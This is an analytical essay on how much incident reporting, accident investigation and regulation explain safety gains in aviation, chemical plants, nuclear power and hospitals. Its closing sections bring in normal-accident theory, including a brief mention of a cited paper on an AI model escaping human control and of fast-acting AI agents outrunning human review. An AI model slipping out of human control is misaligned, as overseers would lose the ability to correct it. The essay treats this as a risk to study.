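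The standard provides for public reporting of the top two tiers, while companies use the lower two internally, so outsiders can see how many releases a company has had but not the warning signs of a worse one. Company-wide totals can also hide a single bad refinery, as BP's did. The Board had asked the United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, to help write the standard, but the union quit the committee in 2009, complaining that industry dominated it.

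### What the American accident data show

Plants in the EPA's programme must report accidents that cause deaths, injuries, significant damage, evacuations or orders to shelter indoors. The EPA counted 1,517 such accidents from 2004 to 2013, or about 152 a year, and 488 from 2016 to 2020, or about 98 a year. This fall of roughly a third is too large to be due to chance. The number of plants covered fell much less, from about 12,500 to 11,700, so the number of accidents per plant also fell.

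The data have several gaps:

- They omit near misses.
- They omit chemicals that are not on the EPA's list, such as the ammonium nitrate that exploded at West, Texas, in 2013.
- Plants report their own accidents, and a plant that closes or leaves the programme may never report its last ones.
- An accident that injures one worker counts the same as one that kills 15 people.
- The first reports, filed in 1999, went back only to 1994, so there is no comparable long record from before the rules.

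The data therefore suggest that plants have become safer since the early 2000s, but they cannot show how much safer the plants are than they would have been without the programme.

### The rules change with the government

The EPA has rewritten the programme repeatedly. It added duties in January 2017, withdrew most of the new prevention measures in 2019, and brought several back in a stronger form in March 2024. Under the 2024 version, some plants would have to study safer technologies and, in certain cases, adopt them. A plant that had a reportable accident would need an audit by an outside firm. People living or working within six miles of a plant could request information about its chemicals and accidents. Most of these duties were due to begin in May 2027.

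In February 2026, the EPA proposed to remove or weaken many of these requirements. One option would end the outside audits immediately, and another would keep a modified version for ten years. The agency estimates that the proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, more than two-thirds of it from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technology. In its August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year.

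The EPA mainly argues that some requirements duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show that others reduce accidents. Duplication is a fair objection, since two agencies regulate the same equipment. The argument from missing data is weaker, because duties that had not yet begun could not have affected accident counts. Even once in force, an audit rule that prevented one catastrophe in 20 years would hardly change an annual total of about 100 accidents. If regulators kept only the precautions whose effect they could measure this way, they would drop many of those aimed at the rarest and worst accidents.

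### Public access and the fear of attack

In the late 1990s, the EPA planned to put plants' worst-case accident estimates online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could use them to choose targets, and Congress restricted access in 1999. People can still read the estimates in federal reading rooms after showing identification. They can look up plants near their home and up to ten others a month, and may take notes but not make copies.

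The Chemical Safety Board's report on Texas City includes the refinery's worst-case estimate, in which hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, could cause serious harm up to 25 miles away. About 550,000 people lived within that distance. The wind would carry a real cloud over only part of that area, so far fewer people would be in danger at any one time. A national ranking of plants by these figures would help an attacker choose a target.

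Residents need the same information to decide whether to live near a plant, what to do when the siren sounds and whether to demand safer equipment. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, written for campaigners, reports that more than 175 million Americans, including one in three schoolchildren, live under the threat of chemical disasters. The figure shows how many people have an interest in this information, but not how likely a disaster is.

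Emergency services have the most urgent need for information about chemical hazards. Twelve of the 15 people who died in the 2013 fertilizer depot explosion in West, Texas, were emergency responders. The depot had reported its ammonium nitrate to local planners, but the firefighters did not expect it to explode. Planners therefore have to turn the reports they receive into training and instructions that crews can use during a fire.

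Authorities can avoid much of the conflict between disclosure and security by separating the details residents need from those more useful to an attacker. Residents need to know what chemicals a plant holds, how far they could spread, what accidents it has had and how to respond. An attacker would gain more from the position of the tanks, the weak points in the pipework and the guards' timetable. Anyone can already see a plant's size and location from the road. The worst-case distance that chemicals could spread is the hardest detail to classify because it is useful to both residents and attackers. Giving it to people within that distance, without publishing a national ranking, seems a reasonable compromise.

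The EPA put a searchable map of regulated plants online in 2024 and took it down in April 2025.

Sometimes a plant can remove a hazard instead of withholding information about it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the main sewage works in Washington, DC, quickly replaced its tanks of chlorine gas with a form of bleach, so that neither an accident nor an attack could send a cloud of chlorine across the city.

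### Private peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear companies have their plants inspected out of public view by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site, watching the work and questioning employees. The team then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

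INPO does not publish the grade or the report. It discusses the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face the heads of all the others. A bad grade can also raise a plant's premium with the industry's mutual insurer.

Peers have a reason to be strict because Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation, and another serious accident could close plants that were not involved. The companies also had little to lose by sharing information, since most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers.

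INPO's influence was clearest at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, an industry body, then sharply criticised the owner's senior management, which contributed to the departure of the company's two top executives in early 1988.

Secrecy probably makes staff and reviewers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgement. A campaign group sued for access to INPO reports held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold material that companies had supplied voluntarily. Before 2002, both INPO's reviewers and government inspectors missed the corrosion in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. INPO's record therefore supports adding peer review to public regulation, but it is little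 evidence of how peer review would perform alone.

### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA lets selected employees of aircraft manufacturers check and approve designs on its behalf. It has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design better. These employees remain on the manufacturer's payroll.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. False sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

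In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, about four in ten respondents who did this work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing was competing with Airbus to deliver a new model quickly, so a strict reviewer could cost the company money and anger the managers who decided the reviewer's future. An INPO reviewer from another company has no such boss at the plant under review and would share the damage from an accident there.

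The FAA also did not act in time on a warning from its own analysts. After the first crash, they estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who certifies designs on its behalf, and allowed fines for managers who interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must now also tell the FAA about safety-critical changes to software that controls an aircraft.

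## How much of the improvement reporting and scrutiny explain

Airlines became far safer while confidential reporting, independent investigation and closer regulation spread. But over the same decades, jets replaced propeller aircraft, and crews gained ground-proximity warnings, simulators and better forecasts. Chemical accident records start too late to separate the effects of reporting and scrutiny from those of other changes. Airline records go back further, and hospitals have tried to copy aviation's reporting on a large scale.

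### The airline record since 1957

Barnett's death risk per flight is the fairest measure over long periods. Mary Katherine Higgins's thesis *Airline Safety* (1987), which Barnett supervised, gives this risk for the established US airlines over 30 years. Barnett and Wang's article for the Flight Safety Foundation adds another ten years.

| Period | Death risk per domestic flight | Practices that began |
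|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 1 in 988,000 | |
| 1962–66 | 1 in 1,087,000 | |
| 1967–71 | 1 in 2,064,000 | NTSB (1967) |
| 1972–76 | 1 in 2,599,000 | Full independence for the NTSB (1974 law); NASA's reporting system (April 1976) |
| 1977–81 | 1 in 11,018,000 | |
| 1982–86 | 1 in 10,157,000 | |
| 1987–96 | 1 in 6.5 million | |

The risk fell from about 1.0 per million flights to 0.4 by 1972–76, and then to 0.1. Roughly two-thirds of the total drop came before NASA's system could have had much effect. The later fall was proportionally larger, 74% against 62%, and came just after NASA began taking reports. There are three reasons to doubt that its size and timing are strong evidence for reporting.

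First, airlines elsewhere improved just as suddenly. Higgins also tracked 13 large international airlines, 11 of them foreign. The risk of death on their flights fell sevenfold, from 1 in 616,000 in 1971–75 to 1 in 4.3 million in 1976–80. Britain's confidential reporting scheme, one of the first outside the United States, opened in 1982, after this improvement.

Second, the figures are based on very few crashes. The US airlines lost the equivalent of 1.9 full aircraft in 1977–81. One more crash without survivors would have raised the risk from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 7.2 million.

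Third, accidents in general, which are common enough to show a trend, did not start falling faster. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the economics of airline safety, Rose (1991) examined whether the 1978 deregulation of fares and routes had made flying more dangerous. She fitted a trend to US accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and found that later rates stayed close to it. NASA's reporting system opened only two years before deregulation, so her result also means that reporting produced no visible break in the trend. Reporting could have reduced accidents while deregulation increased them, with the two effects cancelling out, but the data don't require that explanation.

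The rapid growth in reports to NASA also did not bring a clear improvement over the next two decades. The death risk was higher in 1987–96 than in the previous decade, though Barnett and Wang found that chance could easily explain the difference.

Worldwide, the improvement has been steadier, with the risk of death per flight roughly halving every decade. Barnett's figures, summarised in MIT's *Study* (2024), show one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77, one per 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

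A single crash can still have a large effect on a year's figures. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the risk at 0.17 per million flights in 2025, or about 1 in 6 million, compared with 0.06 the year before and a five-year average of 0.12. Two crashes, an Air India flight and the collision near Washington, accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, up from 65.

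ICAO and IATA disagree even about whether fatal accidents became more common between 2024 and 2025. ICAO counted ten and then four, while IATA counted seven and then eight. Their counts include different kinds of flight.

### The case for reporting after 1997

Reporting more plausibly explains the improvement in the United States since the late 1990s. Airlines' own reporting programmes date from 1997, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports that the rate of fatal accidents per flight hour in 2001–17 was one-fifth of the rate in 1983–2000. A press account quoted by Econlib, an economics website, credits the improvement to a small group of regulators, executives and union leaders who set up voluntary reporting without punishment after a series of crashes in the mid-1990s.

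The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. The team first reviewed investigations of past crashes, grouped the crashes by type and chose remedies for each type. Only later did it make wide use of pooled voluntary reports. Airlines were also installing a better ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Reporting, investigation and equipment all improved in the same few years, so it is not possible to tell from the timing which mattered most.

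### Rival explanations

*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) attributes the long improvement to more reliable engines, ground-proximity warnings, flight simulators, better navigation and a better understanding of dangerous winds, among other things. It also calls the careful investigation of past accidents a major contributor, but doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed.

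Better machinery is a more likely reason than incident reporting for the fall in US airline accidents that began with an equipment failure. Rose cites a study by Oster and Zorn which found that, at the established airlines, these accidents fell by 71% per departure between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54%. Pilots and controllers wrote most of the early reports to NASA, largely about slips and misunderstandings.

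The ground-proximity warning system has the clearest record of any single device. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is descending towards the ground or approaching rising terrain. The FAA ordered large airliners to carry it soon after the TWA crash of 1974. In the next three decades, no passenger died in US airspace because a large jet with working controls flew into the ground. Congress required collision warnings in 1987, the year after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people.

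Some evidence also favours regulation. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, by requiring more pilot training, better maintenance and, for the first time, a minimum list of equipment. Deaths per boarding on these airlines more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the fall was in accidents due to equipment, pilots and weather, as one would expect from the new rules. However, large airlines cut their accident rate by about as much over the same years without a comparable change in their rules.

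Airlines also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes. In one study that Rose reviews, an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident with passengers on board. In another, they fell 2.3% over two days when the pilots were at fault, and higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of that drop.

Passengers' fear seems to have had little effect. Between 1960 and 1977, when the death risk fell by more than half, a fatal accident had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it at first, but bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks. The regulator could do more damage to a manufacturer than passengers could. After a DC-10 crash in 1979, the maker's shares fell by about 10% in four days, then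 by another 10% when the FAA grounded the whole fleet.

An airline's finances can also affect its safety. Rose found that airlines with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year. A rise of five percentage points in the profit margin was associated with at least 15% fewer fatal accidents, mainly among small and medium-sized airlines. Peter Madsen, who studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern, with accidents most likely when an airline was close to its profit target (*Study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, 2011). Managers just above or below a target may economise on safety without realising it.

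### What differences between countries suggest

Better aircraft don't explain all of the improvement, because countries that fly the same models have different safety records. In 2018–22, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group, according to MIT.

Airlines account for only part of the difference in death risk between rich and developing countries. Barnett and Wang compared airlines from both groups on routes between them in 1987–96. The death risk was the same for both, about 1 in 600,000 flights, compared with 1 in 8 million on domestic flights in rich countries. Good training and a good reporting programme apparently could not make up for worse airports, air traffic control or terrain in developing countries.

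Flying has become much safer even in the less safe countries. Passengers there now face a lower risk than passengers in the leading countries did a few decades ago, according to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020). Yet public oversight in many of these countries remains weak. Countries score an average of 69% in ICAO's audits of how well they supervise aviation, and common failings include too few qualified staff and poor follow-up of known problems. Countries that buy modern aircraft thus seem to gain much of the safety benefit without fully copying the leading countries' institutions. Institutions may explain part of the remaining gap, but so may money, weather and runways.

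In *Airline Safety* (1989), Barnett and Higgins found that jet airlines founded after deregulation had 12 times the death risk of the established US airlines in 1979–86. Both groups had the same regulator, the same accident investigators and the same access to NASA's reports. The result depends on only three airlines with fatal accidents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the following decade. Still, it suggests that a national system of oversight and reporting does not by itself make an inexperienced company safe.

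Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines not on the audit's register. The audit may help prevent accidents, but well-run and well-funded airlines are also more likely to seek and pass it.

### Why the causes have no separate shares

In many cases it is impossible to say what percentage of the improvement came from reporting and what percentage from technology, because each depended on the other.

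Suppose airliners in some country hit hillsides ten times a decade. An engineer has invented a warning device that would prevent nine of these crashes, but airlines won't pay for it until an investigation persuades the regulator to require it. If either the device or the investigation were missing, there would still be ten crashes. Each therefore accounts for all nine of the crashes prevented, and their shares add up to 200%.

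Ground-proximity warnings came into use in much the same way. The device existed before the TWA crash, which prompted both the FAA's order and NASA's reporting system. The sharp fall in deaths after 1976 followed both reforms, and the foreign airlines' record suggests that the device contributed more to it at first.

Protection against wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, took longer. In June 1975, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed while landing in New York during a thunderstorm, killing 113 people. The meteorologist Ted Fujita studied the flight records and concluded that the aircraft had flown into a narrow, violent downdraught, which he called a microburst. Many of his colleagues doubted that microbursts existed until field experiments detected them. After another microburst brought down a Delta jet at Dallas in 1985, the FAA required warning equipment and special training.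 Pilots practised in simulators programmed with winds reconstructed from real accidents. No US airliner has had a fatal wind-shear crash since 1994. Investigators, meteorologists, radar engineers and simulator makers all contributed, and the result would have been much worse if any one of these groups had been missing.

Confidential reports contributed more directly to changes in how crews work together. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain act. The NTSB recommended training captains to listen and junior officers to speak up. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, which John Lauber, one of the researchers behind its reporting system, helped organise. The researchers already had many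 pilots' reports of similar breakdowns in communication that had ended safely. United began the first full training programme in 1981, and most of the world's airlines now have one.

Later reviews found that such training improves crews' attitudes and their behavior in simulators. The reviews could not establish how many crashes it has prevented, because crashes are now too rare.

### Do airlines learn from their near misses?

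A more direct test is to track whether each airline's record improves after an accident or incident. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) did this for US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier problems had varied causes improved more than airlines whose problems all had the same cause. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that when errors are similar, managers can easily blame the pilot and stop there, while a mixture forces them to look deeper.

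Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, asked which near misses airlines learn from. Using US data from 1990 to 2007, they fitted a statistical model that compared each airline with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between airlines such as size or route difficulty. If an airline learns from an event, its later safety record should be better than expected from its history.

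Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that carried no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that category of event had caused accidents before.

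Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because an airline's record tends to return to normal after an unusually bad period even if the airline changes nothing. But that should happen after obscure near misses as well as obvious ones, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

The study also gives an example of what airlines miss. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet approached Burbank, California, too steeply and too fast. It ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Crews had come to accept steep, fast approaches because earlier ones had worked, so nobody treated those approaches as the near misses they were.

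Unlike accident trends, these results support the belief that airlines can learn from near misses. But airlines did not improve after near misses that revealed dangers nobody had yet recognised, which are supposed to be the most valuable kind. The study also could not test the reporting system itself, because every airline in it operated under the same national arrangements.

### When hospitals copied aviation

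Medicine is the best existing test of whether these practices work elsewhere, because hospitals copied them deliberately, have used them for over 20 years, and harm patients often enough for researchers to measure changes in the rate of harm.

In late 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, released *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The range came from applying two studies of patients' records to the whole country. Critics disputed how many of the patients who died would have survived with perfect care. The report cited aviation as a model and called for errors to fall by half within five years. It proposed mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm, and voluntary, confidential reporting of less serious events.

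England collected reports on the largest scale. *An Organisation with a Memory*, a government report of 2000, argued that the National Health Service kept repeating mistakes because it had no way to share what it learned. The National Reporting and Learning System started in 2003. By the late 2010s, staff were sending it about two million reports a year, more than 20 times as many as NASA received from all of US aviation. Most of the English reports described events that had done no harm.

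Congress chose a voluntary system in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports and analyses to approved "patient safety organisations", and plaintiffs generally cannot use that material in court, though the ordinary medical record has no such protection. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and nearly all of those thought it valuable. But the national database meant to combine the reports had only just published its first data, 14 years after the law passed.

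### What happened to patients

Counts of reports are a poor measure of harm, so researchers ask trained reviewers to check a random sample of patients' records for signs of injury from treatment. A team that did this at an English hospital in the mid-2000s found that staff had reported only about 5% of the incidents that harmed patients. The US inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm done in October 2008 to Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65.

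Repeated reviews show whether hospitals became safer:

- Landrigan and colleagues (2010) reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals from 2002 to 2007. They found about 25 injuries per 100 admissions and no significant improvement over the six years. They had chosen North Carolina because its hospitals were unusually active in patient safety.
- The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018.
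- Bates and colleagues (2023) found at least one injury from treatment in 24% of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They judged about a quarter of the injuries preventable.
- Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found a real decline. They tracked 21 kinds of harm in more than 240,000 US patients from 2010 to 2019. The rate fell by between 31% and 39% among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia and those having major surgery.

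The last study is the most encouraging and by far the largest, but it covers a fixed list of harms, such as infections and falls. During the study period, the US government ran national campaigns against many of the same harms and cut payments to hospitals with poor results. Hospitals also adopted checklists for preventing infections. Incident reports may have helped to choose which harms to target, but there is no good evidence that they caused the decline in harms.

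*Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* notes that most research on near misses in health care concerns how common they are and why staff don't report them, and that only a few studies examine whether organisations learn from them.

### Collecting without investigating

Carl Macrae, a psychologist, spent years studying how airlines handle reports of close calls. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, describes his account as a study of how aviation draws crucial insights from close calls. In a 2016 article, *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae argued that health care had copied the most visible part of aviation's system and neglected the part that makes it effective.

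He argued that airlines treat a report mainly as a prompt to investigate. A small team of specialists reads the reports, investigates new or puzzling events and makes sure someone acts. Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything, treated a rising total as success and gave few people the time or authority to follow up. Nurses who filled in a long form and heard nothing back had little reason to fill in another, and doctors reported less than nurses.

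The arithmetic supports him. Spending ten minutes on each of two million reports a year would take about 333,000 hours, the work of roughly 200 full-time staff, before anyone investigated a case. In practice, reviewers in England individually read the reports of death and severe harm, a very small share of the total, whereas NASA's analysts read every report.

More reports would not always have helped. By 2000, the English authorities knew of at least a dozen patients who had died or become paralysed after a drug went into the spine by mistake. Many of the cases involved vincristine, a cancer drug that is safe in a vein and almost always fatal in the spine. The government set a target of ending such errors by the end of 2001. In January 2001, doctors in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, who was 18, and he died a month later. English hospitals lacked a design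 that made the mistake physically difficult. They were later told to give the drug from a small infusion bag instead of a syringe.

In 2014, Macrae and the psychologist Charles Vincent called for an independent body to investigate safety failures across health care. England opened one in 2017 and made it legally independent in 2023. In 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, so the investigator would no longer be separate from the regulator.

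### Anaesthesia and blood transfusion

Two branches of medicine did better. In both, a small group of specialists studied a narrow set of dangers and could change equipment or procedures.

In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at a Boston hospital, borrowed a method from military aviation and interviewed anaesthetists about mistakes and close calls. His team collected 359 preventable incidents and attributed 82% of them to human error. Breathing tubes came loose, and people turned the wrong gas knob or mixed up syringes. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began a systematic study of malpractice claims. The profession adopted standards for monitoring patients' oxygen and breathing, and manufacturers redesigned machines so that some errors became impossible.

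*To Err Is Human* reported that deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, finding a rate nearer 1 in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. Estimates depend heavily on which deaths people attribute to the anaesthetic when the patient was already very ill. Most specialists accept that safety improved greatly, but the causes are uncertain. A randomised trial of more than 20,000 patients tested the best-known of the new monitors, the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood. Staff with the device noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications.

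The evidence from blood transfusion is stronger. Since 1996, a small expert scheme called Serious Hazards of Transfusion has collected reports of serious reactions from British hospitals and checked each case. The reports showed that an acute lung injury was a leading cause of death from transfusion. Laboratory tests often traced it to antibodies in plasma from female donors, who can develop them during pregnancy. From late 2003, the English blood service made plasma from male donors wherever possible. Confirmed or probable cases of the injury from plasma then fell from about 15 per million units to about 3.

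That fall is hard to explain in any other way, and few cases in aviation are as clear. The reports identified the hazard, laboratory work established a mechanism, one organisation had the power to change the supply, and harm declined in the product it changed.

### How strong the causal claim is

The evidence is strongest for investigations that lead to a specific physical or procedural change. After ground-proximity warnings, wind-shear training and male-donor plasma were introduced, the kind of accident each was meant to prevent became much rarer. To explain these declines, an unrelated cause would have had to reduce the same kind of accident at the same time. This supports investigating accidents thoroughly and acting on the findings. It does not prove that the investigator must be independent, since no one has compared similar industries with and without independent investigators. The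 argument for independence is based on incentives and on cases such as the Washington collision, in which the regulator was partly at fault.

There is good evidence that confidential reporting helps find hazards, and promises of protection bring in reports. It is plausible but unproven that reporting also greatly reduced aviation deaths. Most of the fall in US death risk came before confidential reporting began, accident rates then continued on their earlier trend, and hospitals that collected millions of reports saw no clear benefit from doing so. The best evidence that airlines learn from near misses is a study by Madsen and colleagues, but it found no improvement after the less obvious ones.

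The evidence that regulation and inspection improved safety is suggestive. Commuter airlines became safer after stricter rules took effect, but so did airlines whose rules had not changed in the same way. The evidence for public disclosure is the weakest, because passengers who knew about crashes soon returned to the same airlines and aircraft.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that reporting and scrutiny caused much of the fall in accidents. It is easier to defend the claim that they caused some of it, chiefly by showing engineers, trainers and regulators what to fix. If that is right, an organisation that sets up a reporting system without the staff to investigate and the power to make changes should expect results closer to those of English hospitals than to those of airlines.

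## Limits of learning from experience when one accident is too many

The aviation industry learned from fatal crashes how to deal with wind shear, and airlines kept flying while meteorologists and engineers worked on the problem. There might be no second attempt after a laboratory accident that started a pandemic, or after a serious loss of control over an AI model.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI accident could do too much damage to recover from, or that nobody might be able to work out what had happened. Investigators understood the *Challenger* disaster and the 737 MAX crashes well enough to design reforms, but a large AI failure might be harder to explain. Virology may already have had an accident that nobody could fully explain. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s spread around the world.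 Its genes had hardly changed in 20 years, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody has established which, so laboratories could draw no specific lesson from it.

### What small accidents can teach

Hazardous industries reply that they can learn without catastrophes. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidance from a European association of safety specialists, accepts that such industries cannot rely on trial and error and recommends analysing incidents, which are far more common than catastrophes.

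The record before the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 supports this. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the US government later calculated that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential as Bhopal's. None became another Bhopal, because that also required an unfavourable wind and a crowded neighbourhood that had no warning. Engineers could have learned much about toxic releases from those 17.

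This reply fails when a small accident differs from a large one in kind as well as size. Suppose each person who catches a laboratory virus passes it to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, counting the first, which is two cases if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or a change in people's behaviour stops it. A laboratory might contain several escapes of a virus with an *R* of 0.5 and still be unprepared for one with an *R* of 2.

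Small accidents can also become rare while the risk of a large one remains. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes industries in which minor incidents have levelled off but large fatal accidents still come as a surprise.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a deeper reason for pessimism after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. These systems have two properties.

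*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault can spread between processes that seem unrelated. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

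In a system with both properties, several small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and defeat the safeguards. Perrow called this a *normal accident* because the possibility is built into the system, even if such accidents are rare.

Four failures at Three Mile Island combined to produce misleading instrument readings. Three of the failures had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and more than half of the reactor core melted. This is a problem for near-miss reporting, because a report on one of the earlier failures might have described only a fault that staff fixed without difficulty.

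Yet a much closer warning had come in September 1977, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that this could expose the core. The engineer's warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when the accident happened there, 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident. The accident was therefore more preventable than Perrow's account suggests, but preventing it would have required someone to recognise which near miss mattered and tell the other plants.

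Perrow wanted society to redesign, scale back or abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind. He doubted that extra safety devices would help, since each adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Even *Accidents, Normal*, which is sympathetic to the theory, attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* to large, avoidable mistakes. Reporting and investigation can therefore still prevent many accidents.

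Research does not fit neatly into the theory either. A virologist can usually stop work and put the samples back in the freezer, so much laboratory work is loosely coupled until a virus gets out. An AI agent with internet access can take many steps before a person has read the first, so research with such agents is closer to Perrow's dangerous cases.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked for organisations that seldom failed, even though Perrow's theory implied that they would. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, among others, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Their leaders agreed that safety was a priority. Important tasks had backups, and people close to a danger could act on it. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing.

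Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, argued that high-reliability organisations learn without accidents by replacing trial and error with imagination, stories and simulations. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the research on these organisations into advice for managers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises that advice in five maxims, including watching for weak signals of trouble and deferring to expertise.

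Some researchers want AI organisations to adopt these habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that an AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organisation in high-risk uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies similar principles to AI safety research and adds public audits.

The evidence for copying these organisations is weaker than it appears. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the organisations in the original studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so there is time to correct mistakes. The original researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could postpone flying in bad weather. La Porte and a co-author even wrote that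 the staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

Scientists do experiments because they lack that knowledge. Dulac and colleagues offer the space shuttle as a better comparison. It had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved. High-reliability methods are therefore likely to suit the routine side of research, such as storing samples or controlling passwords, better than the experiments themselves.

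### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, drawing on formerly classified records of accidents and close calls. The case should have favoured the more optimistic theory, because the armed forces had strict discipline, ample money and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war.

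He found dangerous mistakes that nobody had planned for. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, thinking it was a human intruder. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft, believing that war might have begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

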